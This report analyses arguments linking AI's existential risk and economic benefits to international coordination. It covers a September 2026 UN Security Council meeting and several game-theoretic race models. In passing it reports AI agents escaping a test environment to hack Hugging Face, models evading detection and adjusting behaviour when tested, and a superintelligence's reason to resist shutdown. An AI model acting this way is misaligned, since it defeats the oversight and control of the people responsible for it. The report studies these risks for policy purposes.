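# How existential risk and economic benefit are used to argue for international coordination on AI

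## What is claimed when AI is called both a danger and a benefit to humanity

Many of the people who build, study and govern artificial intelligence believe both that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity and that it could cure diseases, speed up science and make whole countries richer. From these two beliefs they often conclude that states should act together, whether by warning one another of accidents, agreeing on tests, sharing the technology or banning parts of it. This report calls this reasoning the risk-and-benefit argument. On September 23, 2026, three AI executives, a leading scientist and several governments presented versions of it, and objections to it, to the United Nations Security Council, the fifteen-member body responsible for international peace and security.

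### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

At the UN Security Council's first session on AI, in July 2023, British foreign secretary James Cleverly said that the gains to humanity would "surely be immense" (*United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*). The narrower 2026 meeting was the first the Council devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. France, which held the presidency, argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it gives more people access to expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry, which has both peaceful and harmful uses.

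Two incidents formed the background. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. On the day of the meeting, the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made both claims in one speech. He expected "incredible benefit for the world", dpa-AFX (2026) reported, but also thought that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". His example of the benefit was a molecular machine that Anthropic had just announced, which might provide a way to edit genes. The two dangers he named were misuse, above all to make biological weapons, and models becoming too capable for their developers to control.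 Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists what he wanted from states: narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; systems for evaluating the most advanced models and verifying that states keep their promises; and common testing standards, with a way to notify others of serious incidents.

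Sam Altman of OpenAI offered the Council a choice between a new Renaissance and a new Industrial Revolution "of upheaval and disarray". The most detailed account of his speech is *OpenAI CEO 奥尔特曼联合国演讲*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He said that an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, and that such work would eventually improve medicine and living standards. He also warned that people could lose control of the future because AI moves too fast for them to intervene, or that a few people, companies or countries could keep the power of the strongest models for themselves. He said the risk of catastrophe is unacceptable whether it is 10 percent, 1 percent or 0.1 percent.

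Altman asked for international standards for measuring capabilities, assessing risks and judging whether safeguards are good enough, together with fast incident reporting. The Indian magazine Business Today wrote that both executives wanted "binding international controls". This overstates at least Altman's position, since he left each government to decide how to bring the standards into its own law.

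Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, agreed with the executives about the danger but rejected their explanation of it. Companies often say they cannot slow down because their rivals will not. Bengio replied that the companies had chosen to race: "The race is not a law of nature" (Yeni Şafak, *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). He wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

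Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, disagreed with others in the industry about how to talk about the danger, even though his company had been attacked in July. He said that "fear-based narratives" are not the way to make good decisions about such a basic technology, and that human-like descriptions of AI and images from science fiction stoke fear. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools came with more restrictions. Delangue did not deny that powerful AI is dangerous, but he thought the largest risk was its uneven distribution, since attackers may have better systems than the people they attack, and a handful of companies or countries may hold far more of the power than anybody else. He therefore asked for wider use of open-source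 models and for companies to be required to share the full logs of what their agents do.

Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that AI companies were right to warn that "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster". Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that he promised to put AI at the center of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and that his French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, called for an international framework to regulate the technology.

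Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued for the opposite policy. He said his government's first duty was to ensure that advances in "superintelligence" benefit its own citizens. (The word normally means AI far more capable than humans in nearly all fields, but President Trump had announced the day before that the US government would use it for AI in general.) Kratsios said governments should share good practice and build up their own expertise, but talks at the UN "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

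It is harder to tell how much danger Kratsios conceded. Business Today presented his best-known line, that something "is not a reason to pause" development, as his answer to worries about control. But *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*, from the Polish broadcaster RMF24, includes the preceding sentence, which shows that he was referring to how fast the AI frontier is moving. He did say that Washington had acted to keep that movement safe and responsible, which implies some risk, though less than Amodei or Bengio described.

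Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports a speech in which Fu Cong, China's ambassador, asked states to give development and security equal weight. He called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation against AI's risks, wanted humans to keep the final decision in military uses, and named terrorists and criminal gangs as likely abusers. He spent at least as much of the speech on access, saying that countries have a right to choose whose AI they buy, that exclusive technology clubs hold back smaller states, and that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, with a larger voice for developing countries. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that he returned to the theme on November 24, when he told the Council that AI could become a powerful tool for keeping the peace or a driver of escalation,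 and warned against stretching the idea of national security too far.

The meeting ended without an agreement. No speaker whose remarks made the news denied that AI would bring great benefits or called it harmless. Yet Amodei concluded that states need common tests, Delangue that they should spread open models, Fu that they should work through the UN and share access, and Kratsios that they should mostly look after themselves. Believing that AI is both a danger and a benefit therefore does not by itself settle what states should do. The speakers also disagreed about who can manage the danger. Amodei told the Council that no leader, company or nation could do it alone. Kratsios thought that a capable national government could do most of it, and that an international body would be regulating something it does not understand.

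### Existential risk, catastrophic risk and present harm

The vocabulary for the gravest dangers comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2002 paper *Existential Risks* defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and counts a badly programmed superintelligence among the possible causes. The second half of the definition makes the loss of future benefits part of the risk, so humanity could survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe if it never became what it could have become. Bostrom listed permanent stagnation next to extinction in a 2013 paper. On his definition, a state that banned advanced AI forever to prevent an existential catastrophe might cause one.

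In arguments about AI policy, existential risk usually means the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, that humanity would survive. Speakers and journalists often don't distinguish the two. Yeni Şafak called both of Amodei's dangers existential, but an engineered disease that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential under these definitions. Bengio's extreme case does fit the definition of existential risk. He told the Council in 2025 that AI might come to "operate irreversibly outside of anyone's control" and that states should plan for this even if it is improbable, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of that year's debate.

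Altman applied his percentages to catastrophe, which covers more than extinction. IT之家 does not report whether they refer to the whole history of AI, to each year or to each new model. If the figure of 0.1 percent applies to each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent.

The present harms of AI include fraudulent videos, chatbots that make a mental health crisis worse, and the July break-in at Hugging Face. Some people think these harms deserve the attention that extinction gets. Others treat them as evidence for the larger danger, as Bengio did when he pointed to systems that had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. This inference has some force, since one would fear the same behaviors in a much stronger system. But a person can accept every detail of the break-in without believing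 that AI might end humanity.

For about twenty years after Bostrom's first paper, warnings of extinction from AI stayed mostly among philosophers and a small group of researchers. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter that put the benefits first. The letter called the potential benefits huge and asked for research on how to reap them while avoiding pitfalls. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, focused on the danger instead. Its one-sentence statement said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, including Altman, Amodei and Bengio.

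The 2023 statement mentions no benefit and makes no proposal. It was kept short so that people who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign. Governments paired the danger with the benefit again as soon as they took up the subject, because a government that wants AI for its economy can hardly describe it only as a threat. Cleverly's speech came less than two months after the statement. By 2025 "double-edged sword" had become the stock phrase. The UN's summary of that year's debate, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, opens with it and contrasts AI's power to benefit the world with a possible existential threat from misuse or weaponization.

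### Economic upside and wider benefit

Economic upside covers the growth, medical progress and other gains that people expect from advanced AI. The South Korean president, who chaired the 2025 debate, told the Council that AI could help with low growth and high prices. Some of the expected benefits are not part of economic output, and a country could grow quickly through AI but do badly on all of them. Altman wanted AI to give people more say over their own lives, and Delangue and Fu both cared about who holds the technology as well as how much it produces.

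The evidence of benefit at the 2026 meeting consisted of single cases, such as Amodei's gene-editing candidate and Altman's theorem. These cases show that AI can contribute to research, but not how much richer it would make a country or how much a year's delay would cost. Any argument that balances growth against risk needs at least a rough estimate of both.

### Framing

Framing an issue means selecting some of its features to suggest what the problem is and what should be done. The communication scholar Robert Entman gave the standard definition in 1993. Saying that someone frames an issue does not accuse them of lying, because two people can frame the same event in opposite ways using only true statements.

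The July attack, for example, can be described as a case of agents that left their test environment and coordinated on an unauthorized message board. The problem is then loss of control, and the remedy is likely to be stricter testing or a slower pace. Delangue described the same attack as one that a company repelled with its own AI. In his account, the problem is a defender with weaker tools than the attacker, and tighter restrictions on models could make it worse. Delangue criticized fear-based narratives, but he was also framing the attack in a particular way.

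### Degrees of international coordination

International coordination is any arrangement by which states adjust their AI policies to one another. The term covers everything from an emergency hotline to a treaty with inspectors, so a speaker who calls for "cooperation" commits to very little. The proposals at the meeting can be ranked roughly by how much they would require of a state.

| Arrangement | What a state takes on | Who favored it in September 2026 |
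|---|---|---|
| Exchange of good practice | It shares methods and keeps its own rules | Kratsios, as the limit of what the UN should do |
| Incident reporting | It tells others about serious failures | Altman, Amodei, Bengio, Delangue |
| Common standards | It measures models and risks as others do | Altman, Amodei; Fu wanted technical standards and rules brought closer together |
| Verification | It lets others check its claims | Amodei; Altman wanted states able to confirm compliance |
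| A narrow ban | It gives up one use of AI | Amodei, for biological weapons |
| A general regulatory framework | It accepts common rules for the technology as a whole | Barrot, without a detailed design |

The order is not strict. A ban on AI-designed biological weapons could be fully binding and still require most governments to give up nothing, because they don't want to make such weapons, whereas a voluntary testing standard might delay a flagship product by months. How binding an arrangement is and how much it covers are separate matters. The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings* reported before the meeting that Washington had rejected a global regulator while it was discussing an incident-notification system with Beijing. These positions are consistent because the two proposals involve very different amounts of coordination.

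### Three ways to join the danger to the benefit

The statement that AI is both dangerous and beneficial leaves open how the danger relates to the benefit. People relate the two in at least three ways. The categories are the author's own, and nobody at the Council used these names for them.

The condition claim is that people must make AI safe before they can have its benefits. Bengio made this claim in the 2025 debate when he said, "If we develop and manage AI safely, it does offer extraordinary opportunities". Amodei came close in 2026 when he said that AI's remarkable capabilities bring risks that "must be managed", but he did not quite say that the benefits depend on managing them. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because people already get useful work out of AI even though, as Bengio told the Council, nobody yet knows how to design AI that reliably follows instructions. The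 defensible version covers only the largest or lasting benefits, because a society that loses control of its AI will not keep what it has gained.

The trade-off claim is that more safety means fewer benefits, or later ones. Altman relied on it when he warned, in a remark quoted in The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*, that the industry must not accept too much risk just because the benefits seem "too great and important to slow down". He granted that slowing down would mean losing or delaying some benefits, and said that companies should accept this. Trump, who had told the General Assembly the day before that he would not "stifle growth", saw the same trade-off but refused to accept it.

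A person can hold both the condition claim and the trade-off claim. Delaying a drug-discovery system by two years means going two years without its cures, and skipping the delay might mean never getting them. But a minister who makes the condition claim can tell voters that safety and prosperity go together, while one who makes the trade-off claim has to tell them what they are giving up.

The exchange claim is that states will accept restraint if others give them a share of the benefits. None of the reported speeches of September 2026 contains it. Fu came nearest when he called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" that should not become a game for rich countries, but he asked for the share without offering or demanding restraint in return. An invented example of the full claim would be: "We will allow no training run above the agreed size, provided that the countries with the strongest models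 open them to our hospitals and laboratories at cost." Altman appealed to history instead. In a passage that Arab News quoted, he said that rival countries that did not much like each other have at times responded to a new and powerful technology by joining forces for "shared interests and the collective good". If the interest is shared, states need no further inducement to act on it. The exchange claim is meant for governments that doubt the interest is shared, or that expect to lose by restraint while others gain.

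## The argument for international coordination, premise by premise

Speeches about AI usually get from danger and benefit to coordination in a sentence or two. In full, the reasoning needs at least six premises:

1. Advanced AI poses a serious danger to humanity.
2. The danger crosses borders.
3. No state or company can remove it alone.
4. Rivalry pushes each of them to take more risk than they would all choose together.
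5. The benefits of AI are too large to give up.
6. A workable agreement could reduce the danger and keep most of the benefits.

Someone can reject one premise and keep the others, as Kratsios did when he accepted the benefits and some of the danger but saw little need for states to act together.

### The danger is serious

The worry about losing control starts from how developers train AI. They reward a system for its behavior but mostly can't see the reasons behind it, and many different goals would produce the same good behavior in training. The system might therefore act quite differently once people rely on it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that the strongest current models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behavior, so passing a test is limited evidence of how a system will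 act elsewhere. A superintelligent system could do great harm without hating anyone. It might seek resources that people also need, and it would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it could not pursue its goals while off.

Nobody can measure how likely this is, because the technology doesn't exist yet, so the estimates are educated guesses. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, rely on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on the scale of a permanent loss of human control. The paper uses 15 percent as the chance that the winner of a race to superintelligence causes a catastrophe.

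The political scientist James Fearon goes further and asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot conceive of. Rendall and his co-authors reply that people once could not conceive of viruses either, and biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. The analogy shows that a threat can be real even if it is hard to imagine, but not that this one is probable. Their better reply is that even someone who thinks the fears are probably unfounded would be foolish to ignore the danger, because so much is at stake.

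But the danger of superintelligence gives a state a reason to hold back only if holding back makes that state safer. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine that the United States is close to building superintelligence and believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. The US also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, an outcome it considers no better than losing control. If the US government cares only about national survival, it will go ahead, because 10 percent is less than 20.

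### The danger crosses borders, and nobody can remove it alone

If an AI system escapes its developer's control, the harm can spread beyond the developer's country. Roussel and colleagues call this harm a public cost, meaning that it falls on the rival as well as the state that caused it. A state would have good reason to be careful if it suffered all the harm from its own accidents, but it may be less careful than others would like when they suffer part of it.

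But many people who warn about AI have a different danger in mind. In an essay quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". That danger also crosses borders, but it gives the two sides nothing to cooperate on, because a disaster for one would be a victory for the other. Loss of control is a shared danger because, as Rendall and colleagues put it, no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligence. A case for coordination has to show that the shared dangers are large compared with the danger of losing to a rival.

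Even if they are, a state might hope to deal with them by itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build up a healthy lead and use part of it for safety work when the time comes. It could then supervise an international safety regime. Rendall and his co-authors object that this plan assumes China would not attack before the lead became decisive, that Washington could afterwards intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses, and that American leaders would choose to use the lead for safety. Espionage could also eliminate the lead.

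In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to become resilient enough to avoid disaster however the technology develops, rather than try to win the race or slow it. This seems a reasonable precaution against hostile states armed with AI, but it is harder to see how a country could ride out a superintelligence that nobody controls.

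The most hopeful way for a state to act alone is to do the safety research and give it away. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. A state that worked out how to make superintelligence follow instructions would have a similar reason to publish the method, and other states would have a reason to adopt it. One country might therefore remove much of the danger without a treaty, so the premise that nobody can remove it alone is too strong as it stands. However, somebody would have to find the method in time, and it would have to be cheap enough for developers who are behind to use. Rendall and his co-authors cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) in 37 countries, and some of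 the projects were run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If a single careless project can cause a catastrophe, everyone's safety depends on the least cautious developer.

### Rivalry makes everyone take more risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. With probability s, the winner's AI works and the winner receives 1. Otherwise there is a disaster and every team receives 0. A team that loses to a successful rival receives 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

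Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, at se/μ = 1/n. The level of safety s is then μ/(en), capped at 1, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that level.

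With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. It rises to 80 percent with five teams, and falls to zero with two teams at half the enmity. Each team in this model picks the level of safety that is best for itself given what the others do, so none of them is being reckless.

In the model, the chance of disaster also rises, surprisingly, from one half to two thirds if each of the two fully hostile teams learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. This complicates proposals, such as Altman's and Amodei's, for states to measure and report the capabilities of their models. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder trust, and trust lowers enmity. When enmity is low, it is sometimes safer for all teams to know every team's capability than for each to know only its own. The model therefore doesn't show whether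 openness is safer in general.

The model's assumptions also bias it towards racing. Enmity cannot exceed 1 and the payoff from a disaster is fixed at 0, so for a team at full enmity, human extinction is no worse than coming second. Few governments would say they hold that view.

### Whether there is a race

A model of racing teams is useful only if there is a race. Several writers doubt that the United States and China are racing, at least towards superintelligence, but there is some evidence that they are. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In late 2025 the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. Perry World House's *The Artificial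 General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) treats the race as a fact and predicts that it will intensify.

Rendall and colleagues, by contrast, see neither the secrecy nor the tight technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. They say China does not publicly talk or act as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

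Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, suggests that people talk about competition with China because it is nearly the only way to get both American parties to spend public money, and because it helps companies fend off regulation. She accepts that some executives sincerely believe what they say. Her main complaint is that Chinese leaders are listening too. If they come to believe that falling behind means permanent subjugation, they will either hurry to catch up or look for ways to stop everybody else, for example by disrupting the supply of advanced chips from Taiwan. Either reaction would confirm American fears. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave made a related point in 2018, when they warned that the rhetoric of an AI race carries risks separate from those of an actual race.

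The evidence on China's intentions is thin. Public statements can't rule out a secret project, and a plan by one company is not a national policy. The competition between companies is much easier to see, and it might be enough to make developers careless. But if the only race were among American companies, the US government could slow it down without other countries' cooperation, and the case for an international agreement would be weaker. Opponents of such regulation argue that it would let China take the lead, so the belief in a race with China can produce the same carelessness as an actual race.

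### Whether racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing would be a mistake even for a state that cares only about its own survival. They ask what would happen if, as the racers assume, superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational and know this.

Their first answer is that an American project could provoke a war. If China's leaders believed that the project was about to cancel out their nuclear deterrent, they would have a reason to attack the data centers before it succeeded. The United States could feel safe from such an attack only if China failed to grasp what superintelligence means, if the project stayed secret, or if China expected to win. But if China has not grasped it, the United States has nobody to race against. A project of that size is very hard to hide. And China would expect to win only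 if the race was close, in which case the United States would not have enough of a lead to slow down for safety.

The United States might also lose control of the system it built, which would be especially dangerous because the system could defeat every army. One state could get too far ahead for others to catch up only if AI improved extremely fast, and that would leave little time to work out how to control it. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their fellow citizens that it gave their country over foreigners, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

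This argument works well against anyone who holds both assumptions, but it has less force against a government with more modest aims, such as better cyber defenses and faster growth. Katzke and Futerman say that pursuing a general technological lead need not include a race to superintelligence. That may be true, but companies could reach superintelligence by gradually improving general-purpose models, without any government ever facing a clear decision about whether to race. Fearon also thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligence. If he is right, there is less reason to race for military advantage, but also less reason to fear that a rival would start a war over it.

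### A game between two states

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. People who think the race is unavoidable describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. A small game with invented payoffs can produce either dilemma.

Two states each choose to show restraint or to race. If both show restraint, each gets 6 and there is no catastrophe. If one races alone, the probability of catastrophe is 0.2, and otherwise the racer gets 10 and the other state gets 2. If both race, the probability is 0.25, and otherwise each gets 5. In a catastrophe, each state loses L. On average, a lone racer gets 0.8 × 10 − 0.2L, the other state gets 0.8 × 2 − 0.2L, and two racers each get 0.75 × 5 − 0.25L.

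| Cost of catastrophe | Both restrain | Racing alone | Restraining alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 5 | 6 | 7 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| L = 20 | 6 | 4 | −2.4 | −1.25 |
| L = 50 | 6 | −2 | −8.4 | −8.75 |

At L = 5 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the other state holds back, racing brings 7 instead of 6, and if the other state races, racing brings 2.5 instead of 0.6. Both therefore race and get 2.5 each, although each could have had 6 if both had held back. A promise will not help, because each state would gain by breaking it. They need an agreement with inspections and penalties, and the penalty has to be larger than the 1 a state gains by cheating. If inspectors catch only half of all cheats, the penalty has to be larger than 2.

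At L = 20, each state does best by doing what it expects the other to do. If the other restrains, restraining yields 6 and racing yields 4. If the other races, racing yields −1.25 and restraining yields −2.4. This is Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, which game theorists call a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others. An agreement has to give each state enough confidence that the other will restrain, but it needs no punishment. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if a state thinks the other is more than about 37 percent likely to restrain. That supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

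At L = 50, restraint is better for each state whatever the other does. Even if its rival races, racing too raises the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 25 percent, and the added expected loss is more than the state could hope to gain. The states only need to know how bad a catastrophe would be, so they don't need inspectors, and the useful kind of agreement is one to share evidence about the danger.

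The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at L = 10, and restraint becomes best in every case at L = 43. Much of the dispute about whether coordination is possible is therefore about how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the prize. Hunter Ash, in a 2026 post quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, wrote that the winner takes all and "there is no pause button". He thought an agreement would make sense only if the chance of doom were well above 50 percent. The essay replies that if a pause is worth 0, winning is worth W and doom is a loss of D, a state prefers a joint pause to racing alone once the chance of doom exceeds W/(W + D). Ash's 50 percent is correct if doom is as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent.

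This condition does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, so fear of losing can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Ash's worry about losing still matters, though, because the worse it is to lose, the more the states need to trust each other. Suppose that in the game above, at L = 20, the state left behind gets −10 instead of 2 when there is no catastrophe. The game is still a stag hunt, but a state should now restrain only if it is at least 84 percent sure that the other will too.

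One reader of the essay raised a different objection, that leaders have personal stakes. A leader who believes superintelligence would cure aging may expect to live more or less forever if it is built quickly and to die if it is not, so the prize may look as large as the risk.

More elaborate models have similar thresholds. The model by Roussel and colleagues sets the value of a safe victory at 1. W is the winner's advantage over the loser, s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. For two evenly matched states, pausing together becomes stable when the loss from catastrophe reaches W(1 − e^(−B))/(2(1 − s)) − 1, where B = (1 − s)/σ. If the winner takes everything (W = 1), s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, the threshold is about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. Lowering W to 0.7 reduces it to about 0.8 times.

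The paper's model also covers the case where one state is ahead, which the symmetrical game leaves out. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees its only chance to win. An agreement would then have to offer or threaten something that matters to the laggard in particular. The paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper argues that governments already see the potential harm from a catastrophe as rising, and cites open letters, polls and new safety institutes. These show concern, but none of them led a state to give up anything it wanted to build.

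*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) is less hopeful. Its model assumes it is certain that exactly one of two countries will build artificial general intelligence, so the countries choose only between a normal pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. When the first mover's advantage outweighs the perceived risks, countries tend to speed up. When the risks outweigh the advantage, cooperation becomes more stable, though the countries may still speed up. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

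Abraham and her co-authors expect the incentive to accelerate to persist until states can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the risks. The small game shows why the knowledge has to be common. Suppose one state believes that L is 20 and the other believes that it is 5. The state that believes L is 5 will race whatever happens, and the other will race too if it knows this. A state that wants restraint therefore has to convince its rival of the danger.

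### The benefits are too large to give up

People often cite large benefits as a reason to race, but they can also be a reason for restraint, depending on who gets them and how. In the game at L = 20, the states needed only to trust each other. If the lone racer's prize rises from 10 to 20, racing alone is worth 0.8 × 20 − 4, or 12, while restraining together is still worth 6. The prisoner's dilemma returns, although the danger has not changed. If the value of joint restraint then rises from 6 to 13, restraining together is again worth more than racing alone, and the dilemma disappears. The states still have to trust each other, and somewhat more than before, because each must now think the other at least 53 percent likely to restrain.

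An executive who tells governments that the first country to build superintelligence will have a new Renaissance gives them more reason to race alone. Governments have more reason for restraint if someone shows them that they could still have most of the cures and economic growth under an agreement. Werner's proposal takes this second approach by giving other countries structured access to the strongest models, partly so that they stop fearing irrelevance.

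The premise is doubtful in one respect, because the largest figures are usually for AI in general. Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate of 17.1 to 25.6 trillion dollars a year worldwide, but much of that might come from systems well short of superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman think a set of specialized systems, each better than humans at one thing, could plausibly bring economic benefits similar to those of a general one. If so, states could give up superintelligence and lose fairly little. But some researchers expect that AI that speeds up its own development could pack a century of technological progress into a decade, and the world would lose a great deal by giving that up. Economists have tried to estimate how much risk such growth could justify.

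A person could also drop this premise and still want coordination. If the benefits were small, the natural agreement would be a permanent ban, which would require other states' participation just as much. The size of the benefits mostly determines what kind of agreement is worth having.

### A workable agreement can keep most of the benefits

Arms control is rare even when it would save every side money. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman rely on, explain this by a conflict between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that they learn how to defeat that state. The conflict is worst for technologies that are used throughout an economy and whose military and civilian uses look alike. AI in general is such a technology, and Katzke and Futerman admit that controlling all of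 it is unlikely to work.

They are optimistic about coordination on superintelligence because it would need enormous data centers, which satellites can see, and because no country's economy depends on it yet. States could keep the computers that train the largest models apart from those that run military systems, so that inspectors could visit one without seeing the other. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips would supplement satellite monitoring.

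This may not last. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and Katzke and Futerman concede that such improvements, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder. An agreement that worked for only ten years could still be valuable if researchers used the time to learn how to control superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues also think joint safety research might succeed where limits on development fail, and suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety as a first step.

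The two halves of the premise also conflict. A limit on the size of data centers is fairly easy to check, but it would stop large models for designing drugs as well as weapons. A rule that exempted medical research would keep more of the benefit, but to enforce it, inspectors would have to find out what each large training run is for, and states may be least willing to show them that.

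## Weighing economic growth against the risk of extinction

Before agreeing to limit AI, a state will want to weigh the danger it would avoid against the growth and medicine it would give up. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) compared the two by putting a value on human life, as governments do when they set safety rules.

### Jones's model

Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow at rate g while people use it, but kills everyone with probability δ in each year of use. People choose how many years, T, to use it, and afterwards keep the level of consumption they have reached. Consumption that starts at 1 ends at e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT).

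To compare consumption with survival, Jones gives death a utility of 0. In the simplest version, a year of life with consumption c has a utility of v + ln c, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. The constant v is the value of a year of life at today's living standard, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a typical value for a year of life is about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so he sets v at 6.

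Expected utility is then e^(−δT)(v + gT). One more year of use adds g to the utility of the survivors, but it also puts all they have, v + gT, at risk with probability δ. They should stop when the gain equals the expected loss, g = δ(v + gT), which gives

T = 1/δ − v/g.

The size of the population and the weight given to future years drop out, because they multiply the gain and the loss alike.

With growth of 10 percent a year and an extinction risk of 1 percent a year, T is 100 − 60, so people should use the AI for 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises about 55-fold and humanity has a 67 percent chance of surviving. On these assumptions, the gain in consumption justifies a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a risk of 2 percent a year, the formula gives 50 − 60, which is negative, so people should not use the AI at all. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up".

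The 40-year gamble raises expected utility only from 6 to 6.70. By the author's calculation, stopping after 20 years would secure 78 percent of that gain and lower the chance of extinction from 33 percent to 18 percent.

### How quickly extra wealth stops mattering

The logarithm may overstate how much people care about becoming very rich. Economists often use functions that flatten faster as consumption rises. A parameter γ sets how fast, and it equals 1 for the logarithm. At γ = 2, utility in Jones's model is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption, so no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. With an extinction risk of 1 percent a year, people should then use the AI for only 4.5 years, which raises consumption by 57 percent at a total risk of 4 percent. At γ = 3, they should stop after 2.4 years.

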